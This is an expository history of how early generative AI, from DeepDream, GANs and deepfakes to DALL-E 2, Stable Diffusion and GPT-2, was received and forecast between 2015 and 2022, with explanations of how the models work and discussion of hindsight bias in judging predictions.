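# How the Public, Researchers and Forecasters Recognised Early Generative AI, 2015 to 2022

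## What could image and text generators do between 2015 and 2022?

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) refers to computer programs, called generative models, that learn from a large collection of examples and then produce new text, images or other data resembling them. In 2015 these programs wrote sentences that lost their meaning halfway through and produced blurred pictures 32 pixels wide. By the end of 2022 they wrote usable essays and could turn a typed description into a picture that passed for a photograph. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, opened ChatGPT, a text generator that users chat with, to anyone who registered, and many people noticed the technology for the first time.

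Until then, researchers had published most of their steps as they took them, usually with samples and sometimes with code, while other people commented, made forecasts and placed bets. Readers can use that record to work out who noticed early, who judged the systems correctly and who foresaw their successors, if they know what the systems were and who had access to them.

### How the models produce output

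A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained the method with an alphabet of four letters, h, e, l and o, and the word "hello" as the entire training text. Given the letter h, the untrained network returns a score for each possible next letter: 1.0 for h, 2.2 for e, −3.0 for l and 4.1 for o. The program converts these scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all four, which gives o about 84% and e, the correct letter, about 13%. Training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, by a tiny amount to raise the score of e and lower the rest, and repeats this many times across the whole text. To write, the program draws a letter at random according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. OpenAI's later GPT models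 predict words or pieces of words and use a different network design, the transformer, but they generate text by the same repeated prediction. GPT-3, the subject of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters, compared with about 3.5 million in a network that Karpathy trained on the essays of the investor Paul Graham.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other, an arrangement that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proposed in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and compared to counterfeiters and police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D takes any picture x and returns D(x), the estimated probability that x is real. Both train on a single quantity,

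V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real pictures and the second over random inputs. Each update of the discriminator pushes V up and each update of the generator pushes it down. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks flexible enough, the optimum lies where generated pictures have the same distribution as real ones and D(x) is ½ everywhere, so that the discriminator does no better than a coin toss. In practice the generator can collapse into making a few pictures over and over. After training, only the generator remains in use. The basic design takes no description from the user, so a GAN trained on faces returns some face, not a requested one.

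Diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step. In training, the program takes a real image x₀ and blends in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The factor ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as the step number t grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives x_t and t and learns to estimate the noise. In the training procedure given in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the program picks t at random for each training image. Generation reverses this process. The program starts with pure noise and produces a series of slightly cleaner images until it reaches a finished one, as *On Conditioning the Input Noise for Controlled Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2022) describes. In a text-to-image model, a second network converts the prompt, the user's typed request, into numbers that steer every step towards an image that fits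 the words.

To make DeepDream images, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (*Inceptionism*, 2015) took a Google network built to sort photographs into categories, chose one of its layers and altered a photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike with each pass. Animals appeared throughout the images because the training pictures showed mostly animals. The first DALL-E was instead, in effect, a language model for pictures. It treated a caption of up to 256 symbols and an image of 1,024 symbols as one sequence and predicted the symbols in order (OpenAI, *DALL·E*, 2021). Alongside it, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and hobbyists soon used it to steer other image generators.

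### Fifteen systems and who could use them

Image generators could produce sharp pictures of faces several years before they could produce sharp pictures from captions. The model in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues, 2015) could produce scenes that nobody had photographed, such as a stop sign flying in blue skies, but only at 32 by 32 pixels. StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), generated faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels but took no captions. It also left blobs resembling water droplets, which disappeared only with the redesigned StyleGAN2, according to *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020). In 2022, DALL-E 2 generated images from captions at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, compared with 256 by 256 for the first DALL-E, according to Platformer's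 *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*.

Developers often announced a model long before the public could use it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI presented GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear of misuse and released a much smaller one. OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 through an API, an interface for software developers, in a private beta that people had to apply for. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, almost eighteen months after the GPT-3 paper. The code in OpenAI's *DALL-E* repository leaves out the part of the first DALL-E that makes pictures from text. DALL-E 2 began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), and in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) OpenAI promised to admit up to 1,000 more a week. Stable Diffusion matched DALL-E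 2's photorealism in August 2022 and was open to the public almost at once, according to *Ten Years of Image Synthesis* (2022).

| Date | System | What it could do | Where it failed | Who could use it on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2015 | Character-level recurrent networks | Imitate the look of Shakespeare, Wikipedia pages and mathematical proofs; close brackets correctly | Sentences made no sense; web addresses were invented | Anyone able to run the code that Karpathy published that day |
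| 18 June 2015 | DeepDream (Google) | Fill photographs with animals, towers and pagodas | Repeated motifs from its training pictures; took no text | Nobody outside Google; programmers from 1 July |
| November 2015 | alignDRAW | Draw tiny pictures for new captions | Blur; Mansimov and colleagues could not tell its cats from its dogs | Programmers |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN (NVIDIA) | Produce lifelike faces | Droplet-shaped blobs; took no text | Programmers, by March 2019 at the latest |
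| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Continue a prompt coherently for a page or more | Repetition, sudden changes of topic, fires burning under water | Anyone able to run code, but only a small version |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Write short news articles that readers barely told from human ones; pick up a task from a few examples | Contradicted itself in long passages; stumbled on whether cheese melts in a fridge | Nobody outside OpenAI; approved applicants from 11 June |
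| 5 January 2021 | DALL-E (OpenAI) | Draw unlikely combinations from a caption | Mixed up objects and colours as their number grew; rewording could break it | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| From early 2021 | CLIP-guided notebooks | Make dreamlike pictures for almost any prompt | Objects melted into one another | Anyone willing to run a notebook in a browser |
| 29 June 2021 | Copilot (GitHub and OpenAI) | Suggest lines and whole functions of program code | Suggestions could be wrong or insecure | Programmers admitted from a waiting list |
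| July 2021 | DALL-E mini | Imitate DALL-E on a smaller scale | Smeared faces, low resolution | Anyone |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Make photorealistic pictures and edit parts of them | Garbled lettering; attributes on the wrong object | 200 selected people; open sign-up from September |
| May 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Make photorealistic pictures that followed the caption closely | Pictures of people came out worse | Nobody outside Google |
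| July 2022 | Midjourney, open beta | Make polished, painterly pictures | Hands and lettering | Anyone with an account on the chat service Discord |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Match DALL-E 2 in photorealism | Lettering; scenes with several objects | Anyone, including on their own computer |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Answer questions, write essays and code, hold a conversation | Stated falsehoods with confidence | Anyone who registered, free of charge |

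On release day, outsiders could judge several of these systems only by the developer's samples, which were not typical output. OpenAI chose its GPT-2 samples by hand and wrote that getting a good one took a few tries, with about half of attempts reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. For DALL-E, OpenAI used CLIP to rank 512 images for each caption and showed the top 32. It disclosed this and said that the ranking could improve the samples dramatically.

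### Awareness, appraisal and anticipation

"Saw it coming" can mean quite different things. One is awareness, which means having heard that a system, or a kind of system, exists. By 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for its API. The applicants must have known that the API existed, but applying does not show whether they could judge the model.

On the day OpenAI announced DALL-E, Willison (2021), a programmer, called the examples "astonishing" in his blog note *DALL·E* and remarked that a request for a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog yielded exactly that. This was an accurate description of the published pictures but a generous appraisal of what the system could do at the time, because the pictures had been selected using CLIP's ranking.

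Anticipation is a recorded, dated expectation of what later systems will do. In February 2019 the GPT-2 team wrote that they expected translation, summarising and similar skills to improve with more data and computing power. This was an early example of reasoning from size, which researchers soon expressed in formulas known as scaling laws. GPT-3 confirmed the team's expectation fifteen months later. A forecast is more useful when it also names the year by which something should happen. Several participants in the discussion behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) thought that models much larger than GPT-3 would keep improving. They were right, but it is hard to say how much they had foreseen because their forecast included no year or test.

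Awareness of a system, judgement of its output and expectations about its abilities can each occur without the others. DALL-E's developers knew of their own system and described its weaknesses in detail, yet they reported that they "did not anticipate" its ability to transform one image into another on instruction. People can also expect more than a system's output justifies. A forum post that borrowed the title of Karpathy's essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced it with the words "Latest AI success implies that strong AI may be near", although the networks were producing lines like "a company is a meeting to think to investors". It is even possible to judge a system's output without knowing that the system exists. In one of the GPT-3 experiments, about 80 Americans had to decide whether news articles of some 500 words came from a machine, which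 required no knowledge of GPT-3. They were right 52% of the time on its articles, where guessing would give 50%.

### Dated statements and later recollections

People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Selection also makes past predictions look more accurate than they were, because people who were right have reason to mention it and others have reason to quote them, while wrong guesses are usually forgotten. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people guess at random on a yes-or-no question and 50 are right. If 25 of those 50 later mention their guess, but only 5 of the people who were wrong do, then 83% of the reported guesses will be correct, although only half of all the guesses were.

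Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, recalls that the essay "went viral" in 2015 and finds it easy to see why. That is believable, and it is evidence of awareness among programmers. But Thomas was writing ten years later, while studying how modern language models work, and a memory of excitement does not establish what readers expected at the time. The essay itself is better evidence of what Karpathy, at least, expected. He was delighted with the results but still wrote that the network would not replace Paul Graham "anytime soon".

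Documents from the time also record opinions that would be lost in a later account that divided people into believers in scale and doubters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* demonstrated how much could be gained from size, but it also warned that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with another method, such as learning from human judgements.

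A date does not fully remove selection bias, because people look hardest for old posts that came true. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and public bets are safer, since they record every participant's answer before the outcome is known. The dates also need checking. OpenAI's current online list of DALL-E milestones places the DALL-E 2 paper in March 2022, but an archived copy, OpenAI (2022), gives April. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022), published in the magazine Fortune, reported the launch on 6 April. With the wrong month, someone who predicted such a system on 1 April would seem to have been describing a product that had already been shown.

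## How were image generators received, from DeepDream to Stable Diffusion?

Several image generators drew large audiences between 2015 and 2022, but commentators responded to them differently. At first they mostly treated Google's DeepDream as a curiosity. From late 2017 they discussed face-swapped videos and invented faces as tools for deception, and in 2022 many artists came to see image generators as a threat to their work. These concerns overlapped, though, and someone joked about machines taking an artist's job as early as the night the DeepDream pictures came out.

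### DeepDream, 2015 and 2016

Mordvintsev wrote DeepDream late one night in May 2015 and posted some pictures on an internal Google website. It was still afternoon in California, and the pictures spread quickly through the company, according to Miller's *DeepDream*. One of them, a squirrel-like creature covered in eyes, reached Reddit and Facebook before Google explained where it came from. In *teaching the machine to hallucinate* (2015), a MetaFilter discussion, one commenter remembered seeing the squirrel on Facebook with a caption crediting a neural network. It looked so much like the effect of hallucinogenic mushrooms that the commenter decided the credit "couldn't possibly be correct".

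Others in the discussion were delighted ("we straight up live in the future"), and several compared the pictures to LSD. One person called the research cool but never wanted to see the images again. Press coverage was similarly light in tone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google builds neural network, makes it hallucinate* (2015) likened the results to the human habit of finding familiar shapes in random patterns. *Android Dreams*, on the design blog WebUrbanist, was a little more worried. People in creative jobs had consoled themselves that "at least robots can't make art", but the post said this comfort "really goes out the window". This greatly overrated DeepDream, which could not draw anything a client might ask for.

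Google released the DeepDream code on 1 July 2015. Twitter users posted the hashtag #deepdream more than 10,000 times in the first six days, according to *Google DeepDream* (Know Your Meme, 2015), and a Reddit forum for the images had about 800 subscribers that month. The software was hard to install, so volunteers set up websites that processed people's photographs. *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (Tyka, 2015) listed seven of these sites, and *The best 10 Deep Dream images* (Burgess, 2015) reported on 10 July that one had a backlog of up to a week. An article on the website of Gray Area, a San Francisco arts foundation, later credited DeepDream with making neural networks "a household term", though 10,000 posts are weak support for that claim.

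DeepDream images were everywhere "for a month or so" and then vanished, Bailey (2019) recalled in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*. By late July, Tyka, who had helped create DeepDream, was already writing of "cutting through the kitsch" to find the interesting experiments. Bailey thought people soon tire of an effect once anyone can apply it. The training pictures probably hastened this, because 12% of them showed dogs, which made one DeepDream image look much like the next. Hertzmann, who gives that figure in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, suspects that the dogs also helped to make DeepDream popular. Mordvintsev disagreed that the method had run its course and told Bailey that more selective users could still find "a beautiful universe of patterns" in the same network.

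On 26 February 2016 Google and the Gray Area foundation opened an exhibition of 29 works made with neural networks, which they auctioned to raise money for the foundation. Gray Area's *Google's Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art* reports that about 800 people came to the opening and puts the proceeds at roughly $84,000, while the foundation's other article gives almost $98,000. The top price was $8,000. One buyer, who had just spent a few thousand dollars, called it the first art he had seen "that works more like a science project". A former intern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thought it felt like an advanced version of Photoshop. Brueck (2016), writing in Fortune, asked in *Google's Computers Are Making Thousands as Artists* why "Google's bots" could make art if art is what makes people human, and added that a team of researchers and artists had fed them the images.

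Rhizome, a digital art organisation, drew attention to workers whom this coverage mostly left out. DeepDream depended on ImageNet, a database of 14 million pictures that tens of thousands of people had labelled for tiny payments. Questions about whose labour a generator uses and who profits from it attracted little notice in 2015 but became central in 2022.

DeepDream had a lasting influence on a smaller group. Some people told Mordvintsev that they had chosen their doctoral research because of it. The artist Mario Klingemann learned a new programming language to use the code and then looked for ways to get rid of the dogs in its images. By February 2016, universities in London and New York were offering courses on machine learning and art, according to Tyka's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (2016).

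### Face-swapped videos, from late 2017

On 2 November 2017 a forum opened on Reddit for pornographic videos in which a program had replaced the performer's face with a celebrity's. It soon had several thousand visitors, according to Anderson, an engineer at Stanford University. The videos became known as deepfakes, after the Reddit user who had started posting them.

The usual deepfake program used one network, the encoder, to compress any face into a short list of numbers describing its pose and expression. Two other networks, the decoders, learned to turn those numbers back into a face, one for the performer and one for the celebrity. To make a fake, the program encoded the performer's face in each frame and passed the numbers to the celebrity's decoder, which drew the celebrity with the performer's expression. By 2019, most available tools needed around 250 pictures of the target, according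 to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

The first detailed report was *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), which Motherboard, the technology site of the media company Vice, published on 11 December 2017. Cole described a video that pasted the face of the actor Gal Gadot onto another woman's body, and acknowledged that it was "barely her own face". But she expected that it would soon be "trivially easy to fabricate believable videos" of people doing things they had never done. Part of this came true within weeks, when forum members produced FakeApp in mid-January 2018. The app let people without programming skills make such videos, though with varying success. Vice later recalled that panic followed as more outlets picked up the story.

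Much of the panic about deepfakes concerned politics. NPR (2018) discussed what might happen if someone fabricated a video of a world leader, and Cole told the broadcaster that politicians, like celebrities, were easy targets because so many pictures of them exist. Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub banned deepfake videos. DeepDream had held the public's attention for a month, but deepfakes stayed in the news for longer. *Conjecturing fearful futures* (Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, 2021) examined how journalists presented deepfakes as the future of fake news, using eighteen months of coverage from January 2018.

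Journalists were right that faking video would become easier, but many of them focused on harm to future elections when deepfakes were already harming women. Deeptrace, a company that sold detection technology, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. Cox, reporting the count for Vice that October, noted that 96% were pornographic and concluded that people were still using the technology mainly "to target and harass women". All of the pornographic videos showed women. Deeptrace had a commercial interest in alarm, but even its *Mapping the deepfake landscape* promised to cut through "some of the hyperbole".

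Deepfakes also had admirers. In December 2020, MIT Technology Review (2020) listed its favourite examples of synthetic media, some useful and some just funny. The same article misdated Cole's discovery to 2018, only three years after she reported it in December 2017.

### The Christie's portrait, October 2018

On 25 October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred picture of a man in dark clothes, printed on canvas. Obvious, a group of three 25-year-olds in Paris, had made it with a GAN trained on 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. They signed it with the formula used to train a GAN's two networks. Christie's had estimated the price at $7,000 to $10,000. An anonymous telephone bidder paid $432,500 including fees, according to *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500* (Dobush, 2018).

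Christie's had advertised the portrait as "not the product of a human mind", and Obvious had used the motto "creativity isn't only for humans". Many newspapers repeated the idea. Reuters called the Christie's sale the first auction ever of art created by artificial intelligence. It was the first at a major auction house, but Google and Gray Area had held an auction of such art in San Francisco two years before.

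Artists who worked with GANs were angry. Eleven days before the sale, *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think* (Bailey, 2018) quoted one of them, Robbie Barrat, on the human work behind such a picture, which includes choosing the training images, designing and training the network, and selecting from the results. Barrat, who was 19, had another reason to object, because Obvious had used code he had put online. On the day of the auction, he posted the portrait beside the output of his own network and asked whether he was crazy to think the group had simply used that network. Tom White, an academic and artist in New Zealand, ran Barrat's model and found the results "suspiciously close", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie's Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence*.

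Hugo Caselles-Dupré, the technical member of Obvious, conceded much of this. He told Bailey that crediting the machine had been "clumsy communication" from a time when nobody was paying attention, and that the group would never have done it if they had expected 400 press articles. He also said the program was "not really that impressive in the end", a more sober assessment than Christie's was giving its customers.

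Critics disliked the picture. Jerry Saltz of Vulture called it "100 percent generic", and Klingemann compared it to a children's connect-the-dots drawing. *We must not let the art market hoodwink us* (Luke, 2018), in *The Art Newspaper*, called it "an epically dumb work of art" and made fun of the excitement over its price. Luke was not hostile to the technology and praised Ian Cheng and Pierre Huyghe, who had shown works involving AI in London that year. Bailey preferred at least twenty other AI artists to Obvious but was grateful for the publicity, and thought that public confusion about AI was part of the portrait's value. He expected it to sell for at least three times its estimate, and it sold for more than forty times the upper figure.

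The wording of the publicity may have affected how people assigned credit. In the first experiment in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read an account of how an AI artwork was made and rated how human-like the system seemed. Those whose ratings were above the median gave the AI an average responsibility score of 4.75, compared with 3.03 for the others. In the second experiment, some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others read about an AI artist. The second group gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist behind the algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also gave the technologist a larger share of the money and the artist a smaller one. These results make it plausible that the publicity reduced the recognition Barrat's fellow artists received, although the experiments did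 not measure how many newspaper readers believed that a machine had worked alone.

People could be curious about the sale without wanting AI pictures. Earlier in 2018, Christie's had given 300 people at a London conference on art and technology a card each for claiming an AI-generated nude by Barrat. According to Christie's *What Is AI Art?*, only 36 did so, and several of the pictures later sold for six figures. The pictures came as NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that were then unfamiliar, which may have put off some guests who had no objection to the art.

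### Invented faces, 2019

In February 2019 Phillip Wang, a software engineer who had left Uber and was studying AI on his own, set up thispersondoesnotexist.com. Each reload of the page showed another face made by StyleGAN, NVIDIA's face generator. Wang announced the site in a Facebook group about AI on 11 February. He soon told Paez, for *'This Person Does Not Exist' Creator Reveals His Site's Creepy Origin Story*, that it had received 4.2 million visits. By the end of the month, CNN's *Why websites are churning out fake images of people (and cats)* put the audience at about 8 million people, though that figure probably counted some people more than once. Even so, the audience was far larger than the 10,000 posts recorded for DeepDream, and visitors needed no skill, software or photograph to use the site.

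Wang wanted to warn people, telling Paez that "those who are unaware are most vulnerable to this technology." He compared the danger to phishing, which works best on people who have never heard of it. The reaction to his site convinced him that most people were "in the dark" about AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted him as saying that most people did not understand how good AI would become at making images. This prediction was right but vague, since he gave no year and no measure of "good".

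Reporters mostly wrote about fraud. CNN pointed out that a scammer could use the faces to build convincing online identities, and mentioned OpenAI's decision that same month to withhold GPT-2. It also told readers to look for odd teeth, an earring on only one ear, strange skin and smeared clothing. Later experiments tested how well people could tell such faces from photographs. CNN and Paez both said that the faces and deepfakes were made with the same technique, although the common face-swapping programs used the encoder and decoders described above.

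There was enthusiasm too. CNN mentioned a start-up that changed the faces of fashion models to suit shoppers in different countries, and Wang expected the technology to help dentistry and drug research. Paez reported in *'This Person Does Not Exist' Has Spawned a Host of A.I.-Powered Copycats* that copycat sites appeared within about a week. Christopher Schmidt, an engineer at Google, combined StyleGAN images of bedrooms with machine-written advertisements for holiday homes that did not exist. CNN found the results far less believable than Wang's faces. One picture showed a dining table that might have come from a Dalí painting, and one advertisement promised a "relaxing glow of all the electricity products".

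People who followed the field tired of AI-generated images sooner than the public did. In March 2021, *The Life-Cycle of AI Art Techniques* (Hertzmann, 2021) described a cycle that had repeated since DeepDream. Researchers publish code, artists try it within days and share the results on Twitter, galleries show some of the work, and then so many people use the tool in the same way that its style becomes predictable. Hertzmann wrote that "GAN fatigue has set in," but noted that most of the world had not yet seen any GAN art.

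### DALL-E and the CLIP hobbyists, 2021

OpenAI's first DALL-E, announced in January 2021, could draw what a caption described, but the public could only look at the company's examples. OpenAI did release CLIP, its model for matching images with captions, and hobbyists built their own generators around it. Their programs started with a rough or random picture from an existing image generator and used CLIP to score how well it matched the user's prompt. The programs then calculated which small changes to the generator's input would raise the score, made those changes and repeated the process, often hundreds of times.

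Ryan Murdock and an artist known as Rivers Have Wings released free tools of this kind. In *Infinite Images and the latent camera*, the musicians and artists Herndon and Dryhurst (2022) describe "an explosion of experimentation" from spring 2021. AI artists had often trained a GAN overnight and then squinted at the results to see anything promising, but with the new tools they typed a phrase and watched a picture form. An artist called Johannez named the practice "Promptism" in Murdock's Discord group.

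Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell University, wrote in early 2022 that AI art had "exploded" over the previous twelve months. He doubted that most AI researchers would have suspected that existing tools could make such images. This was one student's impression, but he recorded it before DALL-E 2 appeared, so the later fame of image generators could not have influenced it. Morris also called the new art "fully controllable", which was an overstatement because objects in the images tended to blend into one another.

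The scene was lively but small. Its members needed to know where to find new work, and many shared notebooks, which are documents containing code that runs in a browser. Hertzmann mentions a Twitter account that artists and researchers relied on to learn of new papers. It had 16,000 followers, whereas millions had visited Wang's site two years earlier. Press interest had followed the auction price in 2018 and the fake faces in 2019, but there was no similar event during a year of rapid technical progress among hobbyists.

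A few artists had access to DALL-E itself. Herndon and Dryhurst worked with it for months and used it to extend an 1895 landscape by Charles Guilloux beyond its edges, patch by patch, into wall-sized pictures. They were impressed that the trees in the added parts had correct reflections in the water. Their enthusiasm came from long use, though OpenAI had chosen them as testers. They also expected the ease of the new tools to make it harder for artists to produce anything distinctive.

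### The breakthrough year, 2022

DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, again with restricted access. In May, Hertzmann added a note to his account of the cycle, saying that companies were now keeping tools such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney to themselves, so artists could no longer take the code apart. *Synthetic Images Everywhere*, a review of the year, reports that despite the waiting list, more than 1.5 million people had used DALL-E 2 by the time OpenAI opened it to everyone in September.

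People without access to DALL-E 2 could use DALL-E mini, an independent and much weaker imitation that had been free since July 2021. It became a craze only in June 2022, when social media filled with its smeared pictures of celebrities in absurd situations. By July it had been renamed Craiyon, and its users were "flooding" the platforms, according to *Synthetic Images Everywhere*. Its developers had improved it since its release, but it was still far behind DALL-E 2. It had drawn little attention in nearly a year of free access, so its sudden popularity was probably due more to the publicity around DALL-E 2 than to those improvements.

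People used Midjourney through Discord, where they typed prompts into a shared channel and saw one another's results. The year's best-known dispute began in late August, when Jason Allen, who ran a games company, won first prize for emerging digital artists at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney image of robed figures before a bright circular window. He had entered it as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The two judges did not know that Midjourney was an image generator, but said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway. Many artists on Twitter called it cheating. Allen replied that he had spent weeks refining prompts and choosing among hundreds of pictures, much the same human work that Barrat had listed in 2018.

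By 2022 the objections had changed. Critics of the Christie's portrait had mostly complained that it was bad and that its makers had borrowed another artist's code. Critics now worried that generated pictures were good enough to win prizes and perhaps commissions. Stability AI's open release of Stable Diffusion in August made this concern more pressing, because anyone with a suitable computer could run the model and build products on it. The company raised more than $100 million from investors. Adobe, Getty Images and Shutterstock added image generators to their services.

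The models were trained on pictures collected from the web, including the work of living artists, and could reproduce an artist's personal style in seconds. In December many artists boycotted ArtStation, a portfolio website for illustrators, and covered its pages with crossed-out "AI" signs. In the same weeks Lensa, an app that turned selfies into painted portraits, reached the top of the app stores. Many of its users, particularly women, found that it had sexualised their pictures. Women had also borne much of the harm from the first deepfakes, five years earlier.

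Herndon and Dryhurst had anticipated part of the argument in May 2022, when they proposed the word "spawning" for making new works in another person's style with a model trained on that person's work, and called for fair rules about it. They were optimistic about how the dispute would end, writing that people had stopped arguing over whether photography was art once artists could afford cameras. They predicted that within two years "we will think nothing of painters using tools like DALL·E" to try out ideas.

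They were right that the tools would spread, but too hopeful about how peacefully people would receive them. When Christie's held a sale devoted to AI art in early 2025, opponents demanded that it cancel the auction. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction* (2025) defended the artists, arguing that they did far more than type prompts. More recently, *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* still found "persistent resistance" to machine-made art alongside fascination.

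## How were text generators received, from character models to GPT-3?

Generated text took longer to judge than generated images. People could see within seconds that a DeepDream picture was strange or that a StyleGAN face looked real, but a paragraph can read smoothly and still make no sense, and most people saw only selected samples of text. In 2015 the output of Andrej Karpathy's character-level networks mostly amused readers, and in 2019 GPT-2 prompted alarming headlines. The 2020 paper on GPT-3, a much stronger model, drew little comment until outsiders could try the model.

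### Character models and their jokes

When Karpathy published his essay in May 2015, he was training text networks "all the time", and he wrote that their output still amused him. One network gave King Lear the line "O, if you were a feeble sight, the courtesy of your law", which sounds like a speech but means nothing. Thomas remembers that programmers outside the AI laboratories still felt they were in an "AI winter", a period of low expectations for the field, and that the essay showed them how fast the field was moving.

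In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, the language researcher Goldberg tested how much of Karpathy's results needed a neural network. His program counted how often each letter followed each run of, say, ten letters in Shakespeare, then drew new letters in proportion to those counts. This also produced passable Shakespeare. But the method failed on program code, where a bracket may close something opened long before. Karpathy's network had coped with that, so its handling of brackets was better evidence of progress than its imitation Shakespeare.

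Most people who took up Karpathy's method wanted entertainment. Hesse (2016), in *Generating lyrics with RNNs*, trained a network on hip-hop lyrics and got lines such as "Smash the most hat, my man can pay her". That year, the director Oscar Sharp and the programmer Ross Goodwin made *Sunspring*, a short science fiction film in which actors performed a neural network's script with complete seriousness. In 2017, Janelle Shane, a scientist with a humorous blog, trained a network on thousands of paint colour names, and it produced "Stanky Bean" and "Turdly".

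The jokes depended on the networks getting things almost right. Shane's readers learned quite accurately what a small network could do in 2017, but they had little reason to think its successors would soon write whole pages of coherent text.

### GPT-2 and the unicorns

The best-known sample in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, on 14 February 2019, started from a two-sentence prompt about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) recounted that GPT-2 continued it as a coherent news article of nine paragraphs. The article quoted a named scientist and said the unicorns had "something like a dialect or dialectic", but it also gave them four horns. OpenAI stated beside the sample that it had taken ten tries.

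OpenAI withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abuse. The company called its decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said in a live discussion reported by VentureBeat that they were not confident the good uses would outnumber the bad.

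Reporters had received the news about GPT-2 in advance under an embargo, so many reports appeared on the same day. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in The Independent, gave the version that most people remember. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, an accurate headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". The timing added to the alarm because reporters had spent the previous year covering deepfakes. IEEE Spectrum later described how OpenAI's caution fed a "Frankenstein narrative" that often surrounds AI.

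Many researchers were annoyed. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the general response as amazement and concern, but wrote that academics who worked on language were largely negative. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it for publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, made this case in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, writing that "The world promptly lost its mind." According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

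Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at NVIDIA, had a more practical objection to withholding the model. Large models need expensive data and computers, so academics depend on rich laboratories to share their results. Anandkumar told The Verge, in a report that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, that withholding these results put academics "at a big disadvantage", and on Twitter she called the decision "Malicious BS". Others added that outside researchers needed the model to find defences against it.

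OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the popular comparison with Photoshop, arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disliked the headlines as much as the critics did, but still found the text "astoundingly humanlike". Mitchell compared an older text program to a dripping tap and GPT-2 to Niagara Falls.

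GPT-2 contained no new idea, as its critics said, and OpenAI described it as a direct enlargement of an earlier model. On the evening of the announcement, a MetaFilter commenter found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea". The improvement was still large, and it was newsworthy because OpenAI had achieved it mostly through size, which researchers looking only for a new method could easily miss.

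### What OpenAI learned from waiting

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions of the model one at a time and watch how people used each. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the original stance. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text produced by the different versions.

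| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

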